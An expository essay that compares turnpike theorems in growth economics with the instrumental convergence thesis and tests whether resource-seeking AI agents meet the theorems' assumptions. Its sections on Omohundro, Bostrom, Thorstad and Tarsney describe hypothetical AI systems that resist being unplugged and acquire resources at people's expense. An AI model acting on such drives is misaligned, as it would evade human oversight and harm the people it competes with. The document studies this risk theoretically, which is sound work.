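# The assumptions of turnpike theorems, and whether resource-seeking AI agents meet them

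## What turnpike theorems and instrumental convergence each say

A turnpike theorem is a result in growth economics about how best to plan accumulation over a long period. Suppose several planners run the same economy for the same long period, but one wants to end with steel, another with wheat and a third with ships. Under the theorem's assumptions, their best plans are nearly identical for most of the period. Each planner first moves the economy to the mix of stocks that grows fastest, stays close to that mix, and turns towards steel, wheat or ships only near the end. The shared path is called the turnpike, after the American word for a toll highway.

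Instrumental convergence is a thesis about intelligent agents, especially artificial ones. An agent's final goal is what it values for its own sake. According to the thesis, agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, because these help achieve almost any goal. Researchers who worry about advanced AI use the thesis to explain why a system with a harmless-sounding goal might still compete with people for energy, matter and computing power.

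Turnpike theorems and instrumental convergence are similar ideas with different kinds of support. Economists proved the turnpike result from a short list of assumptions and have since studied what happens when some of them fail. The case for instrumental convergence is mostly informal, and the existing theorems cover particular models. If resource-seeking AI agents meet the turnpike assumptions, there is a proof of instrumental convergence, already a plausible thesis, for at least one kind of world. Any assumptions the agents don't meet would show where convergence could weaken or disappear.

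### The von Neumann economy

The theorem's setting comes from *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* by the mathematician John von Neumann (1945). He assumed that goods are made mainly from other goods, often in a circle, with one good used to make a second and the second used to make the first. Each production process turns a fixed list of goods into another fixed list one period later. Durable equipment fits this model because new and year-old machines count as different goods, so a process can take in a new machine and yield a year-old one.

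In symbols, process i at unit strength uses up aᵢⱼ units of good j and yields bᵢⱼ units. The economy runs each process at some intensity xᵢ, which is zero or more. It can grow in fixed proportions by a factor α each period if, for every good j,

α · (a₁ⱼx₁ + a₂ⱼx₂ + … + aₘⱼxₘ) ≤ b₁ⱼx₁ + b₂ⱼx₂ + … + bₘⱼxₘ.

The right-hand side is this period's output of the good, and the left-hand side is how much of it next period's production will need after every process has expanded by α. The von Neumann path is the path of fixed proportions with the largest possible α. Von Neumann proved that such a path exists and that α is unique, but he noted that several mixes of goods might achieve it.

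His assumptions about the technology include constant returns and convexity. Constant returns means that doubling all inputs exactly doubles the possible outputs. A technology is convex if any average of two feasible production plans is also feasible. For example, if 10 machines can make either 20 tonnes of steel or 30 tonnes of wheat, they can also make 10 tonnes of steel and 15 of wheat. Von Neumann's economy has both properties because each process can run at any intensity and processes do not interfere with each other.

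Other assumptions concern the boundary of the system. Von Neumann let natural factors of production, including labour, expand without limit, so scarce resources that nobody can produce do not hold back growth. He also included no consumers outside production. Workers' necessities are an input, like fuel, and all income above them goes back into production. The economy is therefore closed, with nothing entering or leaving it. Zalai (2003), in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*, adds that consumption patterns stay constant and there is no technical progress. In Zalai's reading, von Neumann offered the model as a very abstract metaphor and took care not to present it as a full description of a real economy.

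An invented example with two goods shows how planners with different aims can follow the same path. Suppose every process uses one machine and one sack of grain. A balanced process yields two machines and two sacks, a grain process yields three sacks and no machines, and a machine process yields three machines and no grain. Anything left unused in a period is lost. A planner starts with one machine and one sack, has ten periods, and cares only about how much grain there is at the end. The best plan is to run the balanced process for nine periods, which builds up 512 machines and 512 sacks, and then use them all in the grain process, which yields 1,536 sacks. Running the balanced process to the end would yield only 1,024. Switching one period too early would be far worse, because the planner would enter the last period with grain but no machines and could produce nothing.

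A planner who cares only about machines does the same for nine periods and then runs the machine process. With a horizon of 100 periods, the two planners would act the same way for the first 99. Starting with unequal stocks changes little. A planner with ten machines and one sack of grain has to leave nine machines idle in the first period, but from the second period on holds equal numbers of machines and sacks, as the other planners do.

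### From von Neumann's model to Radner's theorem

Von Neumann read his paper to a mathematical seminar at Princeton in the winter of 1932. It appeared in German in 1937 and in English in 1945, and economists at first received it coldly. The paper showed that a path of fastest balanced growth exists. It included no planner with a goal for the end of the period, and it didn't explain why anyone who wants something other than the fastest balanced growth should follow that path.

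Paul Samuelson took up that question. According to Chu (2021), in *Samuelson Turnpike and Optimal Growth Theory, 1940s–1960s*, von Neumann's article inspired Samuelson's first turnpike paper, which contained a conjecture and was written in 1949 but not published until 1966. The name "turnpike" comes from the 1958 book *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*, in which Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow compared the von Neumann path to a fast highway with minor roads beside it. On a short trip, a driver may do best to ignore the highway. On a long enough trip, the driver does better to go out of the way to reach it, wherever the trip starts and ends.

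Their proof was not quite complete, and it covered only two sectors and paths near the turnpike. It also allowed the exceptions to take up a small fraction of the horizon, so a longer horizon could have more of them. If the fraction were five per cent, a horizon of 100 periods could have five exceptions, and one of 10,000 could have 500.

Roy Radner removed these limits in 1961. *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, republished in 1973, summarizes the result: every best path must stay close to the von Neumann path except possibly for a finite number of periods, and that number does not depend on the path's length (Radner 1973). "Close" refers to the proportions of the stocks. The planner in this theorem has preferences only over the stocks held at the end, and these preferences are the counterpart of an agent's final goal. The proof adds up the growth that a planner forgoes in every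 period spent away from the turnpike.

Radner singled out two conditions as the most restrictive. The first is that the preference over final stocks be homogeneous, which means roughly that scaling all the final stocks up or down scales the planner's score without changing which proportions the planner likes best. However large the stocks are, such a planner prefers to have more. The second is that the von Neumann path be the only direction of growth that earns the highest profit at the prices von Neumann attached to it. This rules out a possibility von Neumann had left open, that several mixes of goods could tie for the fastest growth and planners could grow at the same rate along different paths.

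*Two-Sector Growth, Optimal Growth, and the Turnpike* (Spear and Young, 2013) traces how the word "turnpike" widened from Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow's sense to include a family of models associated with Tjalling Koopmans and Lionel McKenzie. In these later models, the planner adds up utility from consumption along the way. Much of the work on relaxed assumptions uses them. Radner's version is better suited to a comparison with final goals, because the planner's aim enters only at the end.

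### Instrumental convergence and the case of resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the thesis its first detailed form for AI in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These drives include improving themselves, protecting their goals, protecting themselves, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

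In a talk that March, Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will resist being unplugged, even though nobody designed it to, because it can't play chess without power. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that the same reasoning applies to resources, because more space, time, free energy and matter help with almost all goals, and that such an agent has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

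The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea an explicit thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could convert basic resources into almost anything, including more computation, more copies of itself, backup systems and defences. Getting more resources would also become much easier, since one successful self-reproducing probe could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers that plan the planet's future, or walls to protect it. Bostrom extends the argument to goals that look easy to satisfy.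 An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it has made 32, as long as it has no better use for its effort. His thesis therefore covers agents with goals like this, while Radner's theorem excludes planners who can have enough.

Bostrom also qualified the claim. An agent with no easy way to acquire resources may not find it worthwhile to seek more. An agent that starts late may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach. And a convergent motive does not make behaviour easy to predict, because a very capable agent may pursue the same ends by means that nobody else has thought of.

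Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence. The first is that certain things would help to achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents will actually pursue those things. As an example, he says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the case for catastrophic risk needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He also argues that the leading arguments do not establish this claim.

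Radner's theorem lets us infer what the planner does from what is useful to it, but only because the theorem assumes that the planner optimizes and cares only about the final stocks. Whether AI systems optimize is a separate dispute. Thorstad's scruple about robbery is a preference about how to get money, and the theorem doesn't cover a planner with scruples of that kind, however strongly it also wants the final stocks.

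Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He models agents that move through a decision tree with randomly chosen preferences over the outcomes, and asks what most of them would have reason to seek. He concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. He also proves that no measure of power that is convergent in this sense can rank every pair of options, so an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goal often cannot predict its choice. Prediction is more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also works with randomly selected desires and finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's desires. Tarsney reports that Gallow does not count power-seeking as a genuinely convergent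 goal.

In a von Neumann economy, the problem of ranking options largely goes away in the middle of a long plan, because the technology alone determines which mix of stocks to hold. An observer can work out that mix without knowing what the planner wants. But this result has limited generality. Tarsney criticizes earlier power-seeking theorems for depending on substantial assumptions about the agent's surroundings, including a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent allocates resources across regions. The same criticism applies to Radner's theorem, so its assumptions need checking one at a time.

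### The four claims behind the comparison

The turnpike result bundles together several statements that can fail separately:

1. Accumulation comes first. The planner builds up whatever grows fastest and serves its final goal late.
2. Different goals lead to the same mix of stocks.
3. The starting point stops mattering. Planners who begin with different proportions end up on the same path.
4. Exceptions last a bounded number of periods, however long the horizon.

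Instrumental convergence needs only a loose form of the claim about different goals, in which agents' wants overlap. Two agents can want energy and metal in quite different proportions and still both want far more of each than people would willingly give up. The theorem gives a stronger result, that every planner holds the same proportions, and ordinary reasoning about efficient agents does not establish this by itself. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), for instance, an agent divides its resources among its parts until an extra unit adds the same expected utility everywhere. Two agents that follow this rule may well hold different mixes because their utility functions differ. In Radner's setting the mixes coincide because, when the end is far off, growing is the fastest way to serve any of the permitted goals.

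Bostrom's thesis implies that an agent must acquire means before using them, but it does not fix how much of the agent's time acquisition takes up, so it does not require accumulation to come first in the economists' sense. Whether accumulation does come first in that sense matters more for Thorstad's question of degree. An agent that spends nearly its whole horizon on growth, and puts everything it has into it, is much closer to the worrying case than one that gathers what it needs and gets on with its task. The von Neumann economy offers less independent support here than it seems to, because its planner reinvests everything above necessities only for lack of any other use for the goods in the model. The theorem instead shows what kind of accumulation is best. In the example above, a planner who wants only grain spends nine periods out of ten making machines as well.

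The instrumental convergence thesis does not need the claim about starting points. Bostrom's phrase "wide range of situations" requires only that the same means be useful from many positions. Agents in those positions need not grow alike, and his late starter, who finds the accessible cosmos already taken, does not grow as the others do. Even in the turnpike theorem, the starting point still affects the amounts of goods, though it loses its influence over their proportions. In the two-good economy, a planner who begins with twice as much of both goods stays twice as rich to the end.

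Instrumental convergence also does not need a bound on the exceptions, because it is not stated in terms of a number of periods. If the bound did hold for AI agents, however, that would be troubling, because agents with different goals could look the same for a long time. The planner who wants grain and the planner who wants machines behave identically for nine periods, and a longer horizon extends the time during which an observer could not tell them apart.

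### The five assumptions

Radner's theorem relies on two assumptions about what the economy can produce (convexity and unchanging technology), one about its boundary (the economy is closed), and two about who makes the decisions (there is one optimizer, and it has no rivals).

Convexity rules out advantages of size. Suppose 100 machines can make 300 new ones, but 50 can make only 100. If the technology were convex, 50 machines could make at least 150, the average of what 100 machines and no machines can make. Any process that needs a minimum scale to work well violates convexity in the same way.

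Unchanging technology means that the same processes are available in every period, so nobody discovers a better one. Bostrom's agents are unlikely to meet this assumption, since he lists better technology as a separate convergent goal.

In a closed economy, all growth comes from the economy's own stocks. The planner cannot trade with outsiders, as an agent does when it buys computing power on a market, or gather resources from beyond the economy's boundary, as an agent does when it sends probes to other star systems. Bostrom notes in passing that the speed of light would limit such expansion into space to a polynomial rate, whereas a von Neumann economy with α above one grows exponentially.

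The assumption of one optimizer is that a single preference directs every stock in the economy, so no owner of machines has to bargain with or pay an owner of grain to bring the two together. The absence of rivals is a separate assumption, because an agent with complete control of its own stocks may still face others who build up theirs, buy what it needs, or take what it has. Bostrom's clearest case satisfies both assumptions by definition, because it is a "singleton", a superintelligent agent that has no significant rivals or opposition and can settle global policy alone. He wrote that for agents unsure whether powerful competitors exist, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons in ways not yet fully understood, and may qualify his examples in important respects.

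## How the proof works and where each assumption enters

Radner's proof compares what a planner can be sure of obtaining by growing along the turnpike with the most it could obtain after spending some periods away from it. Each period away lowers that maximum by at least a fixed percentage. After enough of them, the planner would have done better to stay on the turnpike throughout, so its plan was not the best one.

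### Support prices

Stocks with different proportions are hard to compare, since one planner may have more machines and another more grain. The proof therefore measures every stock by its value at fixed prices. If good 1 has the price p₁, good 2 the price p₂ and so on, a stock y has the value

p·y = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + …, with one term for each good.

Von Neumann proved that his economy has prices at which no process multiplies value by more than α, the growth factor of the von Neumann path. In symbols, every process i satisfies

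bᵢ₁p₁ + bᵢ₂p₂ + … ≤ α · (aᵢ₁p₁ + aᵢ₂p₂ + …),

and the processes in use on the von Neumann path reach equality. These are the support prices. Von Neumann read α as an interest factor too. If borrowers must repay α units of value for every unit they borrow, the processes on the path just break even and no other process makes a profit.

The proof uses the prices only to measure the value of stocks, so the planner does not have to trade at them or even know them. Since no process multiplies this value by more than α, no combination of processes does either. A closed economy has only its own output to carry into the next period, so the same limit applies to its growth in every period. If y(0) is the starting stock and y(T) is the stock after T periods, then p·y(T) ≤ αᵀ p·y(0) for every possible plan, whatever its purpose.

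### The value-loss lemma

The next step lowers this limit for plans that stray from the turnpike. By the value-loss lemma, for any distance ε > 0 there is a number δ below one such that a period of production at a mix more than ε away from the turnpike's mix multiplies value by at most δα.

The lemma depends on Radner's condition that the turnpike be the only direction of growth that earns the highest profit at the support prices. Under that condition, value grows more slowly than α at every other mix. The lemma also needs a single bound below α for all mixes at distance ε or more from the turnpike, since their growth of value could otherwise come arbitrarily close to α. These mixes form a closed and bounded set, and the growth of value varies continuously over it, so some mix in the set has the highest growth, which is below α. Dividing that growth by α gives δ.

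### The chain of inequalities

Let u(z) be the planner's score for ending with the stock z. The score is homogeneous, so a stock c times as large scores c times as much. The planner starts with some of every good, so it could throw away whatever exceeds the turnpike's proportions, keep the remainder w, and let w grow along the turnpike. This comparison path ends with the stock αᵀw and the score αᵀu(w), and the best plan must score at least as much.

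The proof also needs value to limit the score, because otherwise a planner who cared about a good with a price of zero could score highly with a stock worth nothing. Panek (2020), in *Almost “very strong” multilane turnpike effect in a non-stationary Gale economy*, therefore requires the score to be at most a fixed multiple of the stock's value at the final prices. Only the ratios between prices matter, so we can scale them up until the score never exceeds the value.

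Now suppose that the best plan spends n periods further than ε from the turnpike. Then

αᵀ u(w) ≤ u(y(T)) ≤ p·y(T) ≤ δⁿ αᵀ p·y(0).

The left-hand inequality holds because the best plan does at least as well as the comparison path. The middle one is the link between score and value, and the right-hand one applies the value-loss lemma to the n periods away and the ordinary limit to all the others. Both ends of the chain contain αᵀ. Dividing by it leaves δⁿ ≥ u(w) / p·y(0), or

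n ≤ log(p·y(0) / u(w)) ÷ log(1/δ).

The bound depends only on the starting stock, the size of the value loss and the planner's score for w, so it does not change with the horizon T.

### A worked example with two goods

Suppose that stocks x₁ and x₂ of two goods can produce a total output of

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 × 1.1 × √(x₁x₂),

which the planner can divide between the goods as it likes. The technology in this invented economy is convex and has constant returns. Production needs both goods, and a stock that lacks one of them yields nothing.

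At a price of 1 for each good, the value of a stock is its total amount. The square root of x₁x₂ is never more than half of x₁ + x₂, and the two are equal only when x₁ = x₂. Output is therefore at most 1.1 times input, and it reaches 1.1 only at an even mix. So the turnpike is half and half, its growth factor is 1.1, and (1, 1) are support prices. At a mix of 80:20, output is 2.2 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.88 times input, which is 0.8 of the turnpike's growth factor. More lopsided mixes do worse, so δ is 0.8 for every mix beyond 80:20 in either direction.

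A planner starts with one unit of each good and wants only good 1. If it follows the turnpike to the end, it will have 1.1ᵀ units of good 1 and the same amount of good 2. If it spends n periods beyond 80:20, it will end with at most 2 × 0.8ⁿ × 1.1ᵀ units of both goods together. Even if all of this is good 1, the plan can match following the turnpike only if 0.8ⁿ is at least one half. Since 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.8⁴ is about 0.41, n is at most three. The calculation is the same for a planner who wants only good 2.

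In fact, neither planner ever uses a mix more lopsided than 80:20. The best plan is to produce from an even mix in every period and take all of the last output in the wanted good, which yields 2 × 1.1ᵀ units. The two planners' plans differ only in that last output. The proof allows three exceptions because its comparison path is poor, ending with half of the stock in a good the planner doesn't want.

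The bound also depends on which mixes count as close to the turnpike:

| Mixes that count as away | Highest growth factor, relative to the turnpike's | Most periods away |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond 55:45 | 0.995 | 137 |
| Beyond 60:40 | 0.980 | 33 |
| Beyond 70:30 | 0.917 | 7 |
| Beyond 80:20 | 0.800 | 3 |
| Beyond 90:10 | 0.600 | 1 |

Small departures lose little value, so over 100 periods the bound does not rule out a plan that stays slightly beyond 55:45 in nearly every period. The bound is much more informative about large differences between planners.

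Unequal starting stocks raise the bound but keep it finite. With nine units of good 1 and one of good 2, the starting stock is worth ten, but the comparison path can use only one unit of each. The bound for a planner who wants good 1 rises to ten periods. In practice one period is enough, because the starting stock produces 6.6 units, which the planner can divide evenly. Three units of each good would also produce 6.6, so the two starting points are equivalent from then on.

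A planner with two units of good 1 and none of good 2 cannot produce anything and never reaches the turnpike. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, point out that all proofs in this family assume a comparison path of bounded extra cost, which usually requires the turnpike to be reachable from the starting point. The claim that the starting point stops mattering therefore applies only to agents that start with enough to reach the turnpike.

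### What the final goal can change

The final goal affects the bound only through the score u(w), and only logarithmically. Suppose a planner starts on the turnpike, but the good it wants makes up a millionth of the value of the stock instead of half. If δ is still 0.8, the bound rises from three periods to 61. An unusual goal can increase the number of exceptional periods, but it does not make that number grow with the horizon.

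The wanted good need not be useful for production. Suppose the planner in the two-good economy can also take output as paperclips, one for each unit of output, and that paperclips contribute nothing to later production. Because the turnpike contains no paperclips, the comparison path now follows the turnpike and takes only its last output as paperclips, which yields 2 × 1.1ᵀ of them. No other plan can produce as many, so a planner who wants only paperclips makes none until the last period.

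The planner does not have to be a perfect optimizer either. The proof uses optimality only to show that the best plan does at least as well as the comparison path, so the same bound holds for any planner who does at least that well. A planner in the two-good economy who ends with at least a tenth of the best possible amount spends at most ten periods beyond 80:20. Faulwasser and Grüne report a more general result for discrete-time systems that are controllable, which roughly means that the planner can steer them from one state to another. In these systems, a general form of the value-loss condition holds if and only if both optimal and near-optimal paths stay close to the turnpike.

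This makes the theorem more relevant to AI agents, which may plan well but not perfectly. However, the margin for error has to be a fixed share of the final result. If a planner falls one per cent short of the best growth in every period, its shortfall compounds. The argument then bounds its time beyond 80:20 at up to about 4.5 per cent of the horizon, so a longer horizon allows more exceptions.

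### When the exceptions occur

Radner's argument limits the number of exceptions but not their timing, so a path could leave the turnpike in the middle of the horizon and come back. The claim that accumulation comes first requires the stronger result that the exceptions fall near the beginning and the end.

Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove such a result for problems in which the state changes linearly and costs are quadratic. They show that the distance from the turnpike at time t is at most a constant times

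e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)),

where ν is a positive number that does not depend on the horizon. The first term shrinks as the start recedes, and the second grows as the end approaches, so in the middle of a long horizon both are tiny. Their proof follows the state together with its shadow prices, which measure how much a little more of each quantity would be worth. Near the turnpike this combined system behaves like a ball on a saddle, with as many directions leading in as leading out. A long optimal path comes in along one set of directions and leaves along the other.

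A simpler argument is enough for the two-good economy. Leaving the even mix early loses value and gains nothing, because the planner can still turn all of its last output into the good it wants. In the machine-and-grain economy, leaving the balanced process loses value even in the last period, since the grain process yields only three units of value instead of four. The planner accepts this loss once, because only grain counts at the end.

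### The two conditions Radner singled out

The two-good economy can show what happens without the two conditions that Radner called most restrictive: the homogeneous final preference and the single most profitable direction of growth.

A planner who wants ten units of good 1 and has no use for more can waste nearly all of the economy's potential growth, since over 100 periods the economy could produce about 27,600 units from a start of one unit of each good. The planner can spend 35 of those periods at 80:20 and still end with ten units. Over 200 periods, the planner can spend 78 there. Following the turnpike is still one of the best plans, but many other plans are equally good, and the number of periods they can spend away from it increases with the horizon.

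Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips is a harder case, because it may use extra resources to check its count. If more resources always made success a little more likely, the agent would rank final stocks as a planner with unlimited wants does. The theorem could then apply to it, since the best plan depends only on that ranking. But the gains would soon become tiny, and an agent willing to give them up could follow almost any path. The theorem therefore allows much less planning error when an agent can nearly satisfy its goal.

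For the other condition, suppose the two goods are perfect substitutes, with a total output of 1.1 × (x₁ + x₂). This technology is also convex and has constant returns, and (1, 1) are again support prices. But value now grows by a factor of 1.1 at every mix, so no mix involves a value loss. From the first output onwards, a planner who wants good 1 can hold only good 1, and a planner who wants good 2 can hold only good 2. Accumulation still comes first, and both planners' stocks grow as fast as possible for the whole horizon, but their different goals no longer lead them to the same mix.

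The von Neumann facet is the set of production plans with no value loss. *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie 1976) extended turnpike theorems to models in which the facet contains more than one plan. In such models, the value-loss argument shows that a path comes close to the facet, but not which point on the facet it approaches. The argument's implications for AI agents therefore depend on how far one resource can replace another. If computing equipment is useless without electricity, agents with different goals need both in similar proportions. But if two sources of electricity work equally well, the argument doesn't imply that the agents will choose the same one.

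### Where the five assumptions enter

Convexity guarantees that support prices exist. For any production plan, subtracting α times the inputs from the outputs gives the surplus or shortfall of each good. No plan can leave a surplus of every good, because the economy could then grow faster than α. With a convex technology and constant returns, the results for all plans form a convex set. A flat surface can then separate this set from the region where every good is in surplus, and the slope of the surface gives the prices. A set that is not convex may bend around that region so that no flat surface fits between them. Von Neumann instead proved that the prices exist using a generalization of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but his proof also relies on convex sets.

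Once the support prices exist, the value-loss argument does not use convexity again. Suppose that in the two-good economy, every mix outside the range from 40:60 to 60:40 produces only half as much as before. The technology is no longer convex, since a 39:61 stock can yield less than a suitable average of a 50:50 plan and a 30:70 plan, but (1, 1) are still support prices. The growth factor of a mix beyond 80:20 is now at most 0.4 times the turnpike's, so the bound on the number of exceptions falls from three to zero.

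Control theorists have made this point in a more general form. They usually study costs that add up around a steady state, whereas Radner studied values that multiply along a growing path. Trélat and Zuazua explain that, in their setting, the existence of suitable prices implies strict dissipativity, a condition that limits the time an optimal path spends away from the turnpike. Strict dissipativity requires only a storage function, which assigns a number to every state. Valuing stocks at fixed prices is the special case in which this function is linear.

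Faulwasser and Grüne sketch the proof for any storage function that is bounded below, without assuming convexity. Let L be the cost per period at the turnpike and v the smallest extra cost of a period away from it. Over a horizon of T periods, a path that spends K periods away costs at least C + TL + Kv, where C does not depend on T. If a comparison path costs at most C′ + TL, then an optimal path can spend at most (C′ − C)/v periods away. The terms that contain the horizon cancel, as in Radner's chain.

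*Local turnpike analysis using local dissipativity for discrete time discounted optimal control* (2021) successfully applies the method to an example that is not strictly convex. But Trélat and Zuazua warn that dissipativity over all states is a strong assumption and generally hard to verify. Convexity supplies the prices automatically. Without convexity, the analyst has to find a storage function, and if increasing returns create several turnpikes, no single storage function works for all of them.

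Because the technology does not change, the same p, α and δ apply in every period, and the proof can multiply the limits together. If the technology changed between periods, the support prices might change too. A stock could then gain value because prices changed, and this gain could offset a value loss. Panek handles changing technology by giving each period its own prices and requiring that, over the relevant stretch of time, prices do not rise from one period to the next and the proportional value loss does not shrink towards zero. McKenzie instead derived support prices for optimal paths in a model that changes over time, and his proofs do not need a path of balanced growth.

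The proof uses the assumption of a closed economy to link each period to the next. Panek states it as a requirement that each period's inputs come from the previous period's output, so an agent that loses value in one period has less to invest in the next. If the agent could receive goods from outside, a large enough delivery could make up for many periods away from the turnpike, and the limit αᵀ p·y(0) would no longer apply. If goods could leave the economy, the agent might be unable to complete the comparison path.

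The comparison path also requires one optimizer to control all the stocks. Suppose one agent owns the unit of good 1 and another owns the unit of good 2. Neither can produce anything alone, so neither can choose the path on which both goods grow by 1.1. They would have to bargain, which Radner's proof doesn't cover, although a competitive market can sometimes coordinate them instead.

The absence of rivals matters because the proof treats the set of feasible paths as fixed. The agent can count on the comparison path only if nobody else can block it. Suppose a rival takes half of the agent's output in every period in which good 1 makes up less than 80 per cent of the agent's inputs. Each period then multiplies the agent's stock by only 0.55 with an even mix, but still by 0.88 with an 80:20 mix. An agent with a long horizon therefore does better at 80:20, whichever good it wants in the end.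 Although the technology is unchanged, prices calculated from it alone no longer measure what a stock is worth to the agent. A real rival might also respond to the agent's plan, and the agent would then have to predict the rival's behaviour to work out which paths are feasible.

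## Increasing returns, thresholds and several turnpikes

Many technologies work badly at small scale. A half-built pipeline carries nothing, and a factory needs the same design work whether it makes a hundred machines or a million. Beyond some size, further growth brings no more advantage. Economists draw such a technology as an S-shaped curve, on which each extra unit of stock adds more output than the last at first, and less later. This pattern is called bounded increasing returns, and it violates convexity.

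Increasing returns can undermine the turnpike result in two ways. A planner with a small stock may do better to use it up than to build it up. And if the advantage of size is specific to particular goods, different planners may settle on different mixes of goods.

### The Majumdar and Mitra model

Most research on small stocks assumes an impatient planner who consumes along the way. The discount factor δ measures this impatience. If δ is 0.9, a unit of consumption next period is worth 0.9 units now.

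Mukul Majumdar and Tapan Mitra (1983), in *Dynamic Optimization with a Non-Convex Technology*, solved a simple version with one good. A stock x yields an output f(x), which the planner divides between consumption and the next period's stock. The curve f is S-shaped, and very large stocks cannot sustain themselves, so growth has a ceiling. The planner maximizes

c₀ + δc₁ + δ²c₂ + …,

where cₜ is consumption in period t. Because this sum is linear, the planner does not mind whether consumption comes evenly or in one lump.

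Kamihigashi and Roy (2004), in *Dynamic Optimization with a Nonsmooth, Nonconvex Technology*, extended the solution to curves with kinks and jumps. They rewrite the sum in a way that makes the cases easier to see. Setting aside a stock x costs x units of consumption now and brings f(x) units a period later, which are worth δf(x) today. The gain from holding x is therefore γ(x) = δf(x) − x, and the planner's total is

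f(x₀) + γ(x₁) + δγ(x₂) + δ²γ(x₃) + ….

The starting stock fixes the first term, so the planner only has to choose the later stocks with the best discounted gains. There are three cases:

- **Low δ.** If no stock offers a positive gain, the planner runs the stock down to zero from any starting point.
- **High δ.** If δf′(0) is above one, where f′(0) is the output from an extra unit when the stock is almost zero, even the smallest stock is worth building up. The planner ends at a positive stock from any positive start.
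- **Intermediate δ.** If δf′(0) is below one but some larger stock offers a positive gain, the outcome depends on the start. Below a threshold stock the planner runs the stock down, and above it the planner builds up to, or keeps, a positive stock.

Resource economists call the threshold the "minimum safe standard of conservation". When a fish stock is below it, even an owner with perfect foresight fishes the stock to extinction.

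### A worked threshold

Suppose a stock below 10 grows by 5 per cent a period, a stock of 10 or more yields an output of 15, and the discount factor is 0.9. The technology is not convex, because a stock of 5 yields 5.25, which is less than half of what a stock of 10 yields.

A planner who has reached a stock of 10 can keep it and consume 5 units in every period, which is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50. Consuming the whole output of 15 at once is worth much less, so the planner stays at 10.

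Below 10, a unit kept for one period becomes 1.05 units, which are worth only 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 units today. The planner should therefore either consume everything immediately or save just enough to reach 10. Reaching 10 in n periods requires saving 10 ÷ 1.05ⁿ⁻¹ units of the first output and reinvesting everything until then. The reward is worth 50 × 0.9ⁿ today.

For n = 27, the planner gives up 2.81 units for a reward worth 2.91. For n = 28, it gives up 2.68 for a reward worth 2.62. So building up is worthwhile only if the stock can reach 10 within 27 periods, which means starting with at least 10 ÷ 1.05²⁷, or about 2.68. A planner that starts with 2.7 units builds for 27 periods and then consumes 5 units a period forever, while one that starts with 2.6 consumes its first output and has nothing left.

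The threshold depends strongly on patience:

| Discount factor | Threshold stock | Longest building period worth the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9.52 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 8.23 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 6.14 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 2.68 | 27 |
| 0.92 | 0.83 | 51 |
| 0.94 | 0.0045 | 158 |
| 0.96 | none | no limit |

At a discount factor of 0.96 there is no longer a threshold, because 0.96 × 1.05 is 1.008. A unit saved is now worth more than a unit consumed even when the stock is small, so the planner builds up the stock from any positive start. A planner with a discount factor below two thirds would rather consume the output of 15 at once than keep a stock of 10, and runs down every stock.

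In this example, if a period is a year, a planner who starts with one unit and has a discount factor of 0.92 saves for decades. An otherwise identical planner who is slightly less patient, with a discount factor of 0.90, consumes everything in the first year.

### Clark, Skiba, and Dechert and Nishimura

The idea goes back at least to 1971, when Colin Clark studied the best use of a biological resource with an S-shaped growth curve, also with a linear objective. Skiba's *Optimal Growth with a Convex-Concave Production Function* (1978) brought the problem into growth theory, using continuous time and an infinite horizon. According to Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura's *Critical capital stock in a continuous time growth model* (2019), Skiba suggested that a threshold exists, and W. Davis Dechert and Kazuo Nishimura proved it in 1983 for a certain range of discount rates. Many economists now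 call the threshold a Skiba point.

Dechert and Nishimura's planner has strictly concave utility, so each extra unit of consumption in a period adds less satisfaction than the one before. This planner prefers smooth consumption and would not choose to consume nothing for 27 years, but there is still a threshold. Akao, Kamihigashi and Nishimura (2011) proved in *Monotonicity and Continuity of the Critical Capital Stock in the Dechert-Nishimura Model* that the threshold falls continuously as the discount factor rises. In the worked example it falls in steps only because the planner counts in whole periods and the technology has a jump.

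A planner's taste for smooth consumption also affects whether it accumulates. In their 2019 paper, Akao and colleagues compare two planners that have the same S-shaped technology but differ in how much they dislike uneven consumption. As impatience increases, the planner with the weaker dislike is the first to lose its threshold and run down any starting stock. At some discount rates, therefore, one planner maintains a large stock while the other, equally impatient and starting with the same stock, runs it down. In Radner's theorem, by contrast, differences between planners' preferences matter only near the end.

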